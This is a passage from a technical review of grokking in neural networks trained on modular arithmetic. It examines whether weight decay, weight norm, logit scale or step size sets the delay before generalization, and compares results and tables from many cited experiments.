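Weight decay usually helps a network keep learning, so a spike mostly interrupts progress that would have continued anyway. This fits the results for addition modulo 31, where networks with spikes grokked later and less completely. In some networks without decay, a spike may help by lowering the effective learning rate, but decay removes this benefit because it controls the weight norm.

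Even with decay, though, suppressing the spikes does not always help. Barron and colleagues tried the method of subtracting the average gradient on addition modulo 31:

| ε | Standard cross-entropy | Average gradient subtracted | Corrected cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 94.3% | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| 10⁻¹² | 96.4% | 48.9% | 99.6% |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 96.5% | 49.3% | 99.0% |

Subtracting the average makes the gradients sum to zero but does not restore the lost gradient on the correct logit. With 31 possible answers, that logit gets back only 1/31 of its true gradient. At the two smaller values of ε, margins stalled just above the fp32 threshold, and test accuracy was about half that of the standard loss. So the missing gradient can seriously reduce test accuracy even at λ = 1. The standard loss may avoid this because its spikes repeatedly push examples back below the threshold, although the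 subtraction also changes the gradients on the wrong logits.

### Other networks trained without weight decay

Many other experiments have tested whether grokking needs weight decay, with conflicting results. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, and Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, found grokking without weight decay, but Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, did not. The table compares these results with those of Singh and colleagues, who trained networks with and without a teacher, and with a proof in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*. All entries are for λ = 0.

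| Experiment | Loss | Optimizer | Can the softmax collapse? | Training length | Grokking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov: modular addition, 49% of pairs | squared | gradient descent | no softmax | – | yes |
| Kumar and colleagues: addition mod 23, 90% of pairs | squared | gradient descent | no softmax | – | yes |
| *Statistical Vignettes*: model with one useful feature | squared | gradient flow | no softmax, exact arithmetic | unlimited | yes |
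| Liu, Cao and colleagues: division mod 97 | cross-entropy | Adam | yes, in fp32 | 500,000 steps | yes, with spikes |
| Singh and colleagues: arithmetic mod 107, 30% of pairs, with teacher | StableMax and teacher's probabilities | Adam | unlikely | 15,000 epochs | yes |
| Singh and colleagues: the same without teacher | StableMax | Adam | unlikely | 15,000 epochs | no |
| Xu: addition and multiplication mod 97, 50% of pairs | cross-entropy | AdamW | yes | 50,000–250,000 steps | no |

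Liu, Cao and colleagues also cite examples of grokking without explicit regularization outside arithmetic, from Golechha's experiments on real-world data.

### Squared loss

Squared loss compares each output with a target, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Once a network matches the targets, scaling up its outputs would raise its loss, so the logits don't grow endlessly. There is also no softmax that could collapse. If weight decay helped only by preventing these problems, networks trained on squared loss should not need it.

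Gromov found that a two-layer network without biases kept lowering its training loss after memorizing its training pairs, slowly at first and then somewhat faster as test accuracy jumped. He explains that, past some point, the network can lower its training loss further only by learning the right features. These features were periodic waves, similar to those in the rotation rule. The weight norms grew as grokking began.

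However, Gromov also found that regularization and adaptive optimizers sped up grokking and made it possible with less data. If weight decay contributed to this, it cannot have done so by preventing softmax collapse. But he combined decay with momentum or used AdamW, and he thinks momentum played a major role, so it is unclear how much decay contributed.

Kumar and colleagues also saw the weight norm rise during grokking, in a network with 100 hidden neurons. They attribute the delay in generalization to a switch in how the network learns. At first, in what researchers call lazy training, the network barely changes its internal features and fits the data as well as it can with those it started with. Later it adapts its features to the task and begins to generalize.

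They work this out for a network that has to learn the square of one hidden direction in D-dimensional data. The starting features represent linear functions with strength 1/D and quadratic ones with strength 2s/D², where s sets the size of the quadratic term in the network's neurons. For D = 100 and s = 0.25, the quadratic functions are 200 times weaker. Fitting the task with the starting features alone would take about D²/(2s) examples, or 20,000 here. A network that turns its weights towards the hidden direction can learn the task from far fewer. With an intermediate amount of data, the network therefore first fits its examples with the wrong features, which raises the test error. The remaining training error then drives it to learn better features.

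Kumar and colleagues conclude that theories based on weight decay and a falling norm cannot explain grokking in general. Their networks show that grokking does not always require either one. But those networks were shallow, and the one for modular addition was trained on 90% of all pairs. Prieto and colleagues found that deeper networks trained on squared loss did not grok without decay. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that decay may help other networks by pushing them out of lazy training.

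### A proof that grokking can occur without decay

*Statistical Vignettes* gives exact conditions under which a simple model groks at λ = 0. The label y is 1 or −1. Each input contains one useful feature, sy, where s is a small number, and d noise features unrelated to y. The model multiplies the useful feature by a product of two weights, uv, and each noise feature by a single weight. Let θ = suv be the part of the label that the model gets from the useful feature.

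Because s is small, θ grows slowly, while the noise weights quickly adapt to fit most of the training labels. If there are more examples than noise features, noise cannot fit every label exactly. The remaining error keeps θ growing at the approximate rate

dθ/dt = 2s(1 − d/n)θ(1 − θ)

where n is the number of training examples. If the noise features outnumber the examples, they can fit everything. The error that would drive θ disappears, and the model does not generalize. In this model, then, enough data can make grokking possible without decay, which matches the pattern in neural networks.

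One of the paper's experiments uses n = 400, d = 360 and s = 0.01. With these values, test accuracy reaches 95% when θ is about 0.83. According to the formula, θ starts at 0.01 and reaches 0.83 at a time of about 3,100. Adding weight decay makes θ level off at about 1 − 1,000λ instead of 1. At λ = 0.0001, θ still reaches 0.83, but not until about 3,900. Above λ ≈ 0.00017, θ never reaches 0.83. Weight decay therefore slows generalization in this model and, if strong enough, prevents it.

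The proof shows that a long delay requires neither weight decay nor rounding errors. It is weaker evidence about the usual transformers, because in its setting the useful feature is part of the input from the start. A network learning modular addition has to build its circles first, and weight decay may matter for that step.

### Failures at λ = 0

Xu trained two-layer transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97 at the same time, with three random starts for each weight decay strength λ. All the networks trained with weight decay grokked. The table gives the average step at which they reached 90% test accuracy on addition, and the product of that step and λ.

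| λ | Steps to 90% on addition | λ × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,300 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8,100 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8,500 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9,000 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9,800 |
| 0 | never | – |

The runs at λ = 0 may be too short to support Xu's conclusion that weight decay is essential. Below λ = 0.5, the time to grok grows at least as fast as 1/λ as λ falls. If that trend continued, a network with λ = 0.01 would take about a million steps to grok, four times as long as the longest run at λ = 0. Failure to grok within 250,000 steps therefore rules out only forces at least as strong as a weight decay of about 0.04.

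The sweep is still evidence against Varma and colleagues' suggestion that a second force adds to the effect of decay. If it did, the product in the last column should shrink as λ falls, but it grows slightly from λ = 0.5 to 0.1. In these networks, any second force that acts during the delay must be much weaker than a decay of 0.1. We cannot tell from accuracy alone whether softmax collapse contributed to the failures at λ = 0.

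Singh and colleagues used StableMax, so softmax collapse is a much less likely explanation for the failures they observed. When trained on 30% of the pairs without a teacher, their transformers grokked with λ = 1 but not with λ = 0. This is the closest available comparison of training with and without decay when softmax collapse is not a concern. Under the strict rounding account, the two should not differ, so the result suggests that decay had some other benefit.

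Prieto and colleagues did get a network to grok with StableMax and no decay, but they used a perceptron and trained it on 40% of the pairs. Singh and colleagues' transformers may not have grokked without decay because their training set was smaller, since networks generally depend more on decay when data are scarce. The transformers may also have just needed more time. Singh and colleagues report that grokking with StableMax took around 6,000 iterations, and they stopped the runs without decay at 15,000.

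## Whether the weight norm, the logit scale or the step size sets the delay

Comparing ordinary runs with different λ cannot show whether weight decay shortens the delay through the weight norm, the logits or the step size, because all three usually change together. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues instead held the weight norm fixed and measured how long the network took to grok.

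### Holding the norm fixed

The researchers trained a two-layer perceptron on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 59, using full-batch AdamW with λ = 1. Without intervention, these networks reached 90% test accuracy, the criterion for grokking here, when their weight norm had fallen to about 54.6. The researchers let each network memorize its training pairs, then multiplied all the weight matrices by a common factor after every step to hold the norm at 0.85, 1, 1.15 or 1.3 times that value. They used 16 random starts for each combination of norm and learning rate, and trained for up to 30,000 steps. The table gives the median step at which the networks grokked.

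| Norm held at | η = 0.001 | η = 0.002 | η = 0.004 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 (0.85×) | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 54.6 (1×) | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 (1.15×) | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 (1.3×) | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

The networks grokked at every norm the researchers chose, so 54.6 is not the threshold that the *Omnigrok* account of a critical norm would suggest. Weight decay has brought the norm to roughly that value by the time the network generalizes. But with a limit of 20,000 steps, none of the networks in the bottom row would have grokked at η = 0.001, and a high norm would have seemed to prevent grokking.

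A finer sweep of norms from 0.85 to 1.25 times the usual value gave an exponential law. If ρ is the norm divided by its usual value at grokking, the time to grok is proportional to

e^(7.64ρ)

so each additional 10% of norm roughly doubles the time.

Weight decay multiplies every weight in the matrices by 1 − ηλ, but the clamp's rescaling then undoes this. At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the network ends up exactly where a step with no decay and a 0.1% larger learning rate would have taken it. Once the clamp began, these networks therefore grokked with essentially no weight decay, so a small norm was enough to make them grok quickly, regardless of what kept it small.

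However, the norm has to stay small. When the researchers rescaled the weights once and then let training continue freely, the norm soon returned to its usual course, and the time to grok varied only 1.2-fold between rescalings of 0.7 and 1.3.

They also compared the clamp with ordinary training at λ between 1 and 8. Holding the norm low gave about the same speed-up as stronger decay. They argue that no decay strength can reproduce the long delays at high norms, because decay only lowers the norm. But their comparison left out weak decay, which can evidently leave a network in the slow range. Their unclamped networks at λ = 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, the same as in the third row of the table.

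### Where the exponential law fails

At 1.3 times the usual norm, networks grokked sooner than the law predicts, in 71% of the predicted time for modulus 59 and 39% for modulus 41. Rounding errors may be part of the reason. In a follow-up, *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong repeated two of the high-norm settings for modulus 59 in float64:

| Norm relative to usual | Steps to grok, fp32 | Steps to grok, float64 |
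|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 12,750 | 12,160 |
| 1.25 | 25,400 | more than 60,000 |

At the lower norm, no training example was in softmax collapse, and the grokking times in fp32 and float64 agree. At the higher norm, 31% of the examples had collapsed in fp32, and the network grokked at least twice as fast as it did in float64. The fp32 time is close to what the exponential law predicts, so some of the law's good fit at high norms comes from rounding errors. In float64, the delay seems to grow faster than exponentially. Truong therefore fitted the law only up to 1.15 times the usual norm in the follow-up. The bottom row of the first table deserves the same caution.

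Very small norms can also slow generalization. For modulus 31, a network held at 0.85 times its usual norm memorized the training pairs but did not grok before training ended. Its test accuracy rose only slowly, perhaps because the weights were too small to produce the general rule efficiently.

The exponent also depends on the task. Truong, Doan and colleagues fitted a shared value of about 7.5 to moduli from 41 to 71, although their estimates for individual moduli fell from 7.9 to 7.1 as the modulus rose. The slopes in the follow-up correspond to exponents of about 7.6 for modulus 59 and 6.2 for modulus 97. The law is a useful description of these networks, but nobody has derived it from theory.

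### Why layer normalization weakens the effect

In a one-layer transformer without normalization layers, the clamped norm affected the delay even more than it did in the perceptron. Raising the norm from 0.85 to 1.15 times its usual value increased the median time to grok from 718 to 73,966 steps, or about fivefold for each additional 10% of the usual norm.

With LayerNorm added (a common normalization layer with trainable scale factors), clamping any one group of weights changed the time to grok by at most a factor of two. LayerNorm cancels the scale of the weights before it, so most of the weight norm has little influence on the size of the logits.

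This contrast is early evidence that the weight norm affects the delay through the network's outputs. With or without LayerNorm, the size of the weights still affects how far each step rotates them. If that were the main reason for the delay, the clamp should have kept more of its effect with LayerNorm.

Holding the norm of the output matrix high also delayed grokking only about twofold. This result fits less well, because the output matrix comes after the last normalization layer, so its norm should still affect the logits. The trainable scale factors may have compensated for the high norm, or the activations may have aligned differently with the output matrix.

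Normalization does more than disconnect the weight norm from the logits. In experiments by Singh, Misra and Orvieto, the version that grokked fastest normalized the inputs to the perceptron layers. This does not limit the logits, because the later weights can still grow, so the size of internal activations seems to matter in its own right.

In the attention mechanism, normalizing only the inputs that determine the attention weights prevented generalization, but normalizing only the "values", the information that attention passes on, strongly accelerated grokking. Normalizing both made the network grok only slightly faster than one without LayerNorm.

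LayerNorm is also weaker than the strict limits Yildirim imposed by keeping internal vectors at length 1. Even under those limits, training could inflate the logits through the output matrix, and all of his networks of this type needed normalized output weights to train stably. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) compared the two kinds of normalization without weight decay. All ten networks with fixed-length vectors grokked, after an average of 720 epochs, while none of those with LayerNorm did. However, the paper notes that LayerNorm's trainable scale factors also changed the size of the vectors entering the output layer, so the comparison doesn't show that fixed length itself was responsible.

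### Separating the logits from the norm

To separate the effect of the logit scale from that of the weight norm, Truong kept the clamp and divided the logits by a fixed temperature τ before computing the loss. A higher τ shrinks the logits that enter the softmax without changing the weight norm.

Truong measured the logit scale at the step when the network grokked. This scale is the length of the logit vector after division by τ, averaged over all pairs of numbers. The table shows medians over 12 random starts for addition modulo 59.

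| Norm relative to usual | Temperature τ | Logit scale | Steps to grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23.9 | 3,675 |
| 1.15 | 1 | 34.3 | 12,600 |
| 1.15 | 1.15 | 29.5 | 9,100 |
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,825 |
| 1.15 | 1.5 | 23.1 | 4,700 |
| 1.15 | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 |

Raising the norm by 15% made grokking 3.4 times slower. Raising the temperature then undid the slowdown, although the norm stayed high.

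To express this as a fraction, Truong estimated how long the high-norm network would take if its logit scale were the same as in the first row. Interpolating between the temperatures of 1.3 and 1.5 gives about 5,170 steps. The share of the added time that disappears is

(12,600 − 5,170)/(12,600 − 3,675) = 0.83

The same calculation for addition modulo 97 gives 0.89. The 95% confidence intervals are narrow (0.82 to 0.85 and 0.88 to 0.91), but they cover only variation between random starts, not uncertainty in the interpolation.

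These fractions count steps, which makes the remaining effect of the norm look small. With the logits matched, the high-norm networks still took 1.4 times as long as the baseline for modulus 59 and 1.3 times as long for modulus 97. Comparing logarithms is arguably better, since the delay grows exponentially with the norm. On that scale, matching the logits removes most of the effect, about 72% and 81% respectively, but the norm or something else connected with it also matters.

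For modulus 59, the networks memorized the training pairs in 175 to 200 steps at every temperature, so nearly all of the temperature's effect on learning speed came after memorization.

Truong then combined four norms with three temperatures. The logit scale alone accounted for about 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the time to grok, and adding the norm raised this by only one or two percentage points. This result is weaker evidence than the temperature experiment, because the logit scale at the moment of grokking depends partly on how training went. Truong acknowledges this and bases the causal claim on the temperature.

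A final control addressed the clamp itself, since rescaling the weights after every step might disturb training. Truong trained networks freely for 800 steps, copied each one, and continued the copies in four ways:

| Norm after step 800 | Further steps to grok, mod 59 | Further steps to grok, mod 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered by a factor of 1.15 and held | 1,525 | 1,338 |
| Free to shrink through weight decay | 4,225 | 1,950 |
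| Held at its current value | 7,200 | 6,600 |
| Raised by a factor of 1.15 and held | 24,162 | 21,600 |

The last two rows use the same rescaling procedure, but their delays differ more than threefold, so the delay depends on the norm at which the network is held. The second and third rows show roughly how much ordinary weight decay helped. In runs that started from identical weights, letting decay shrink the norm made grokking 1.7 times faster for modulus 59 and 3.4 times faster for modulus 97.

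### Delays that the logit scale does not explain

With squared loss, changing the temperature cannot separate the weight norm from the logit scale in this way, because the targets fix the size of the outputs after division by τ. If the temperature rises, the network compensates with larger raw outputs. Truong found that the logit scale stayed close to its baseline value, as expected.

Under squared loss, a 15% higher norm still made grokking 1.9 times slower for modulus 59 and 1.7 times slower for modulus 97. Softmax saturation cannot explain this, because squared loss has no softmax. One possibility is that larger weights let the network fit its data with smaller changes in direction, as in the theory of Lyu and colleagues, but Truong leaves the cause open. The comparison with cross-entropy is also inexact, because Truong started the clamp at step 50 for squared loss, before memorization,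 and at step 500 for cross-entropy, after it. Some of the slowdown under squared loss therefore came from slower memorization.

Even with cross-entropy, the delay evidently depends on how a network distributes its norm between layers as well as on the logit scale. Truong kept the total norm constant but shifted some of it from the input embeddings to the output matrix. For modulus 59, this cut the time to grok from 3,962 to 1,825 steps, while the logit scale barely changed, from 24.5 to 24.8. But three of the 12 networks failed to grok, so the median, which covers only the successful ones, may be too low. Shifting norm in the opposite direction also sped up grokking.

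In the transformer without LayerNorm, raising the weight norm by 15% increased the time to grok from 1,238 to 16,112 steps, and a temperature of 1.7 reduced it to 3,462. But the logit scale at grokking was 208 in the fast baseline and 165 in the slowest run, the reverse of what the account predicts. Truong attributes this to the transformer's large and erratic logits and does not calculate a recovery fraction. The experiment confirms that temperature affects the delay in a transformer, but not that the measured logit scale predicts it.

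In networks with vectors of fixed length, the logit scale had little effect on the delay. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* reports that all ten runs grokked at each of four logit scales from 1 to 10, with average times between 580 and 820 epochs. Those logits were bounded from the start, so even the largest scale may have been too small to saturate the softmax.

### Step size

Lyle and colleagues could trigger grokking by raising the learning rate, and they attribute the effect of the norm to the effective learning rate. The clamp experiment makes this explanation unlikely for the long delays at high norms. A network held at a norm of 71.0 with η = 0.008 takes steps about five times larger, relative to its weights, than one held at 46.4 with η = 0.001. The first network took 16,893 steps to grok and the second took 1,492, the opposite of the order expected if relative step size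 set the delay.

AdamW's steps could be shorter than this calculation assumes, because the constant ε shrinks them once the gradients become very small. Large logits could then slow learning through the step size. If they did, raising the learning rate eightfold should have made grokking nearly eight times faster, but at the two highest norms it made grokking only 1.7 times faster.

Large logits can also slow learning by concentrating the gradient on the few examples with the smallest margins, which AdamW does not correct. For two examples with margins of 10 and 12, a temperature of 1.7 lowers the ratio of their contributions from 7.4 to 3.2, so more of the training set influences each step. This could explain why temperature matters even though AdamW rescales its gradients, but the experiments do not test this directly.

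These results are compatible with the finding that a network can get stuck because its steps are too small. Lyle and colleagues used normalization layers, which largely removed the effect of weight size on the logits, and started from a learning rate too low for grokking. The clamped perceptrons already had a learning rate that allowed it. Step size may determine whether a network can change its features at all, and the logit scale may have more influence on the delay once it can.

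The results of Singh, Misra and Orvieto seem to conflict more directly with the temperature experiment. At a constant learning rate, their transformers grokked faster when the logits were multiplied by a larger constant α. This amounts to lowering the temperature, whereas raising it helped in Truong's experiments.

The most likely reason is that Singh, Misra and Orvieto let the norm change. A network with a larger α can produce the same logits from smaller weights, and weight decay can then bring the norm down further. With the norm clamped, the weights cannot shrink, so a larger α only makes the logits larger. The difference between a transformer and a perceptron is a less likely explanation, because a higher temperature also sped up grokking in Truong's clamped transformer. Varying α in one network, with and without the clamp, would show which explanation is correct.

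Their other comparisons show how easy it is to confound these variables. Raising either the learning rate or λ while holding the other constant sped up grokking. When they divided the learning rate by α², the correction that does not suit AdamW, update sizes differed greatly between values of α, but with a constant learning rate they were similar early in training.

Theory also suggests that increasing the output scale can either help or hinder feature learning. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) derives a model in which a larger output scale strengthens the signal that builds new features, until the scale becomes so large that it interferes with them. In the same model, weight decay multiplies this signal and so acts as a learning rate for features.

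### Freezing the norm after memorization

An earlier experiment seemed to show that the norm has to fall for a network to grok, which is what Truong and colleagues conclude in their work on predicting the delay. They trained transformers on addition modulo 97 and intervened as soon as training accuracy reached 99%. The three networks they left alone all grokked after about 2,000 to 4,000 steps. None of the three networks whose norm they froze had grokked by step 30,000, nor had any of the three whose weight decay they turned off.

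The clamp results suggest that the runs with a frozen norm may have stopped too early. Those runs held the norm at its value at memorization, about 109, which is 2.3 times the norm of about 48 that the untouched networks had when they generalized. That ratio is far above the highest level in the clamp experiments, and extending the exponential law to it would give a delay of tens of millions of steps. The extrapolation is not reliable, especially since these transformers had LayerNorm, but it shows that a failure to generalize within 30,000 steps is weak evidence that a network never would.

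The two interventions also overlap, because rescaling the weights to a constant norm cancels weight decay. Both groups of networks therefore trained without its direct effect and differed mainly in whether the norm could grow. The researchers intervened immediately after memorization, while the weights were still large, so the failures are compatible with a need for smaller logits, larger relative steps or a more efficient solution.

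In a fourth group, Truong and colleagues multiplied all the weights by 0.9 once and then continued training normally. This did not noticeably speed up grokking, which is consistent with the later finding that the effect of a single rescaling fades. But with only three runs, they could not rule out a change of up to about 30%.

### The same norm with a different delay

Another experiment changed the networks' internal representations while keeping the weight norm on its usual course. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, trained transformers on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 97. At every training step, they mixed 10% of another example's representation into each example's own, just before the output layer. They also rescaled the weights so that the norm followed the same path as in networks without mixing.

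The networks without mixing grokked after 14,360 steps on average. With mixing and a matched norm, 28 of 30 networks grokked within 50,000 steps, after an average of 22,664. The norm alone therefore cannot determine the delay, because the two groups had the same norm throughout training but their average delays differed by 8,304 steps, or more if we count the two networks that did not grok in that time.

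Truong and colleagues attribute the difference to spectral entropy, which measures how evenly the representations spread over the available directions. It normally falls before a network generalizes, and mixing keeps it high. But mixing also adds information about the wrong example to every prediction, which changes the gradients and probably the logits. The researchers acknowledge that such side effects could have caused the delay. They also found that spectral entropy fell much further in a perceptron than in the transformers, yet the perceptron did not generalize within 80,000 steps, so low entropy is not enough for grokking.

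The experiment is better evidence about the norm. In the networks without mixing, the norm rose and then leveled off before test accuracy improved, even though λ was 1. Grokking with weight decay therefore does not always involve a falling norm.

### Large logits without rounding errors

Large logits slow generalization well before they cause rounding errors. Truong's main comparison used a norm 15% above its usual value, where no training example had collapsed and fp32 and float64 gave nearly the same time to grok. The softmax was therefore still accurate enough when the 3.4-fold slowdown occurred and when higher temperatures removed it. The temperature result thus doesn't support the rounding account, even though higher temperatures reduce softmax collapse, as StableMax and higher precision do.

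Rounding errors did affect the delay at 1.25 times the usual norm, but they shortened it. The rounding account predicts a longer delay, unless the errors set off loss spikes that restarted learning. Truong checked the effect of precision only for the perceptron and modulus 59. The transformer had much larger logits, so rounding errors could have contributed to its delays.

These experiments seriously weaken the weight-norm account in one respect. In the theorems of Boursier and colleagues and of Muşat, a network generalizes as its weights shrink. Clamping the norm prevents this, but the clamped networks still generalized, and did so quickly if the norm was low or the temperature high. Under cross-entropy, weight decay seems to shorten the delay mostly because smaller weights give smaller logits. The theorems may still be right about squared loss, where the norm had an effect that the logits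 could not explain.

The circuit efficiency explanation is more plausible here because it does not need the norm to fall. At a fixed norm, the training loss favors the more efficient circuit, which produces larger logits, but only while larger logits still lower the loss appreciably. Once the softmax is nearly saturated, this advantage becomes very small. Raising the temperature increases it again, and may speed up grokking by doing so.

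## Whether weight decay changes the solution reached or only the time it takes

If weight decay only makes grokking faster, its strength λ should change the delay but not the final network, and a network trained without decay should reach the same solution given enough time and accurate arithmetic. If decay determines which solution a network reaches, networks trained with and without it could stay different however long they train.

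### Stronger decay and shorter delays

Manir and Rupa show the clearest link between λ and the delay. They trained four-layer perceptrons on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, using gradient descent with momentum for up to 400,000 steps, with three random starts for each λ. They measured the delay from 99% training accuracy to 99% test accuracy.

| λ | Networks that grokked | Average delay (steps) | λ × delay |
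|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

The product in the last column changes little, so the delay is roughly proportional to 1/λ. Networks failed to generalize at both ends of the tested range. At λ = 0.002, they did not fit their training pairs within 60,000 steps. At λ = 0.00001, they memorized the pairs, but the pattern in the other rows suggests that they needed about two million steps to generalize, five times as many as they got. The lower end of the narrow "Goldilocks" range that Manir and Rupa describe therefore probably depends on when they stopped training.

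This graded response fits the selection and range accounts. It is hard to explain if weight decay only prevents softmax collapse, because a λ of a few billionths was enough to do that in the one-weight model. Real networks may need a larger λ, but that would not explain why grokking was almost nine times faster at λ = 0.001 than at λ = 0.0001.

Two of Manir and Rupa's runs, one at each setting, suggest that weight decay (λ) affects how long grokking takes more than which solution the network reaches. Doubling λ from 0.0005 to 0.001 cut the delay from 54,000 to 26,000 steps, but the typical size of a weight when the network grokked fell only from 0.0236 to 0.0225.

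Networks without a softmax also need λ to be in the right range. Pracher and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 23 with squared loss. With ηλ at about 0.00003, a network memorized without generalizing. At 0.0003, another reached 90% test accuracy after 8,300 updates. At 0.0018, a third fitted 95% of its training pairs and then fell back to 20%, which they call forgetting. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) reports a similar collapse in networks trained on modular arithmetic with 35% of the labels wrong and λ = 20. Training and test accuracy rose at first, then fell to chance as decay shrank the weights towards zero.

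In transformers trained with AdamW, the delay varies less regularly with weight decay. In Manir and Rupa's sweep, the average delay fell from about 203,000 steps at λ = 0.1 to 35,000 at λ = 0.5, rose to 65,000 at λ = 2, and fell to 24,000 at λ = 5. They took λ = 5 as the best value. But when they trained five networks at that strength, the delay averaged 50,800 steps, the same as in five earlier runs at λ = 1, so λ = 5 may have looked best by chance.

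Describing an older sweep, Nanda and colleagues write that stronger decay led to faster grokking, but the averages they give rise from 3,000 epochs at λ = 0.3 to 20,000 at λ = 3. Either the sentence or the numbers must be wrong.

### Why the comparison needs many runs

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* measures how often networks grok instead of how long they take. Its transformer has only 11,856 weights and is trained on addition modulo 10. A run counts as grokking if test accuracy ever reaches 70%. The gap between memorizing and generalizing is short.

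| λ | Runs that grokked | Average best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 1 | 0% | 2% |

The paper reports ten runs for each row, but ten runs cannot give a success rate of 27%. That figure does match a larger experiment at the same λ, in which 81 of 300 runs succeeded. The first two rows are too close to tell apart because, at a learning rate of 0.003 and at most 7,500 steps, λ = 0.01 could shrink the weights by only about a fifth. The jump from two successes in ten to nine in ten is much more convincing, since chance alone would produce such a large gap less than 1% of the time.

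The larger experiment changed only the order in which the computer added numbers. Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend slightly on that order, and the order depends on how many processor threads share the work. The author trained 300 networks with one thread and again with four, keeping the data, the starting weights and λ the same. Of these, 49 switched between success and failure. One network's best test accuracy fell from 80% to zero, and another's rose from 25% to 100%. But the number of successes hardly changed, going from 74 to 81. Switching from a CPU to a GPU flipped the outcome for 19 networks out of 100, again with almost no effect on the total.

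Comparing a single run with decay to a single run without it therefore proves little, at least in networks this small. The flips are also a different effect from softmax collapse. They went in both directions about equally often, whereas according to the rounding account, rounding errors systematically stop the network from learning.

### Changing the decay partway through training

Turning weight decay off right after memorization seems to prevent or at least delay grokking. Truong and colleagues did this with three transformers, and none had grokked by step 30,000.

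Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, made much smaller changes to λ at thousands of points during the delay. They raised or lowered it by 0.05 to 0.25 for 500 epochs, then restored it and continued training. They used three tasks: deciding whether two numbers are both even or both odd (usual λ = 5), sparse parity (λ = 1.5), and addition modulo 67 (λ = 2). They produced 239,260 altered runs from 70 original ones.

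In one run on the first task, the network fitted its training data at epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at around epoch 9,600. Changing the weight decay coefficient λ before about epoch 5,000 shifted when grokking occurred, but unpredictably. After about epoch 5,500, more decay consistently brought grokking forward and less decay delayed it, and larger changes had larger effects. Test accuracy was still at chance when this pattern began.

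Lin and Wang tested whether the altered networks had reached a different solution by comparing them with the original, each at the point where it first reached 95% test accuracy. They measured the test loss along a straight line between the two sets of weights. A rise in loss along the line, called a barrier, means the two networks lie in separate low-loss regions. On the first task, early changes to λ often led to a separate region, but late changes did not. On modular addition, the barriers were already low well before the effect on timing became orderly. A brief change in decay early in the delay can therefore affect which weights a network ends up with, while a later change mostly affects when it reaches them.

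Weight decay did not need to lower the weight norm to affect the timing. On the first task, the norm stayed within about 4% of its value at memorization for most of the delay, because the loss gradient increased it about as fast as decay reduced it. The orderly response appeared while these two effects were in balance.

Weight decay stayed on in all of these experiments. At the learning rate of 0.001, even the largest change in decay would have altered the weights by only about 12% if the gradient had not opposed it. A barrier between two sets of weights also doesn't necessarily mean that the networks learned different rules, since two networks can compute the same thing with different neurons. On the first two tasks, Lin and Wang selected the rare runs with a long delay and a clean jump. Only 105 of the 1,000 runs they screened on the first task qualified, but they used all 16 runs on modular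 addition.

Removing weight decay after a network has generalized does little harm. Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, trained a small transformer to track how deeply nested each position is in a string of parentheses. After the transformer had grokked with λ = 1, Xu continued training it at four weight decay strengths. The last column shows how well a linear formula could predict the depth from the network's internal representation, where 1 is perfect.

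| λ after grokking | Test accuracy | Weight norm | Linear readout (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.3% | 40.4 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 97.2% | 17.7 | 0.90 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 98.2% | 15.3 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0.71 |

A small neural network could read the depth almost perfectly in all four cases. Decay therefore changed how the transformer encoded the depth but had little effect on its answers. The general rule also persisted when the norm was 2.6 times larger, so keeping it does not require a small norm.

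Xu concludes that decay drives compression after grokking and does not drive generalization. Only the first claim follows from this test. None of the three networks grokked when trained without decay from the start, so decay must have contributed something earlier. Xu's breakdown of the weight updates is consistent with an indirect contribution. Before grokking, the gradient supplied about 98% of the movement along the direction in which the attention weights changed most. At grokking, its share fell to 5%, and decay supplied the rest.

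Whether the solution survives after weight decay is removed may also depend on how long training continues. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes a collapse that occurs well after grokking and depends on the strength of weight decay.

Nobody seems to have published the more informative experiment of turning decay off in the middle of the delay. Lin and Wang's method could be used to do this on modular addition by lowering λ by 2 instead of 0.25 and leaving it there.

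### Fourier structure without decay

It is unclear whether networks that grok without weight decay learn the same rule as those that grok with it. Prieto and colleagues found a few dominant frequencies in a perceptron trained with StableMax and λ = 0, which suggests that the rule is the same, but they call these "very superficial results".

Gromov's networks, which used squared loss, also learned periodic features without needing weight decay. *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, however, argues that two-layer networks form the Fourier structure only if weight decay reaches a threshold. The two results are compatible if this threshold depends on the loss function and the amount of data, and can fall to zero.

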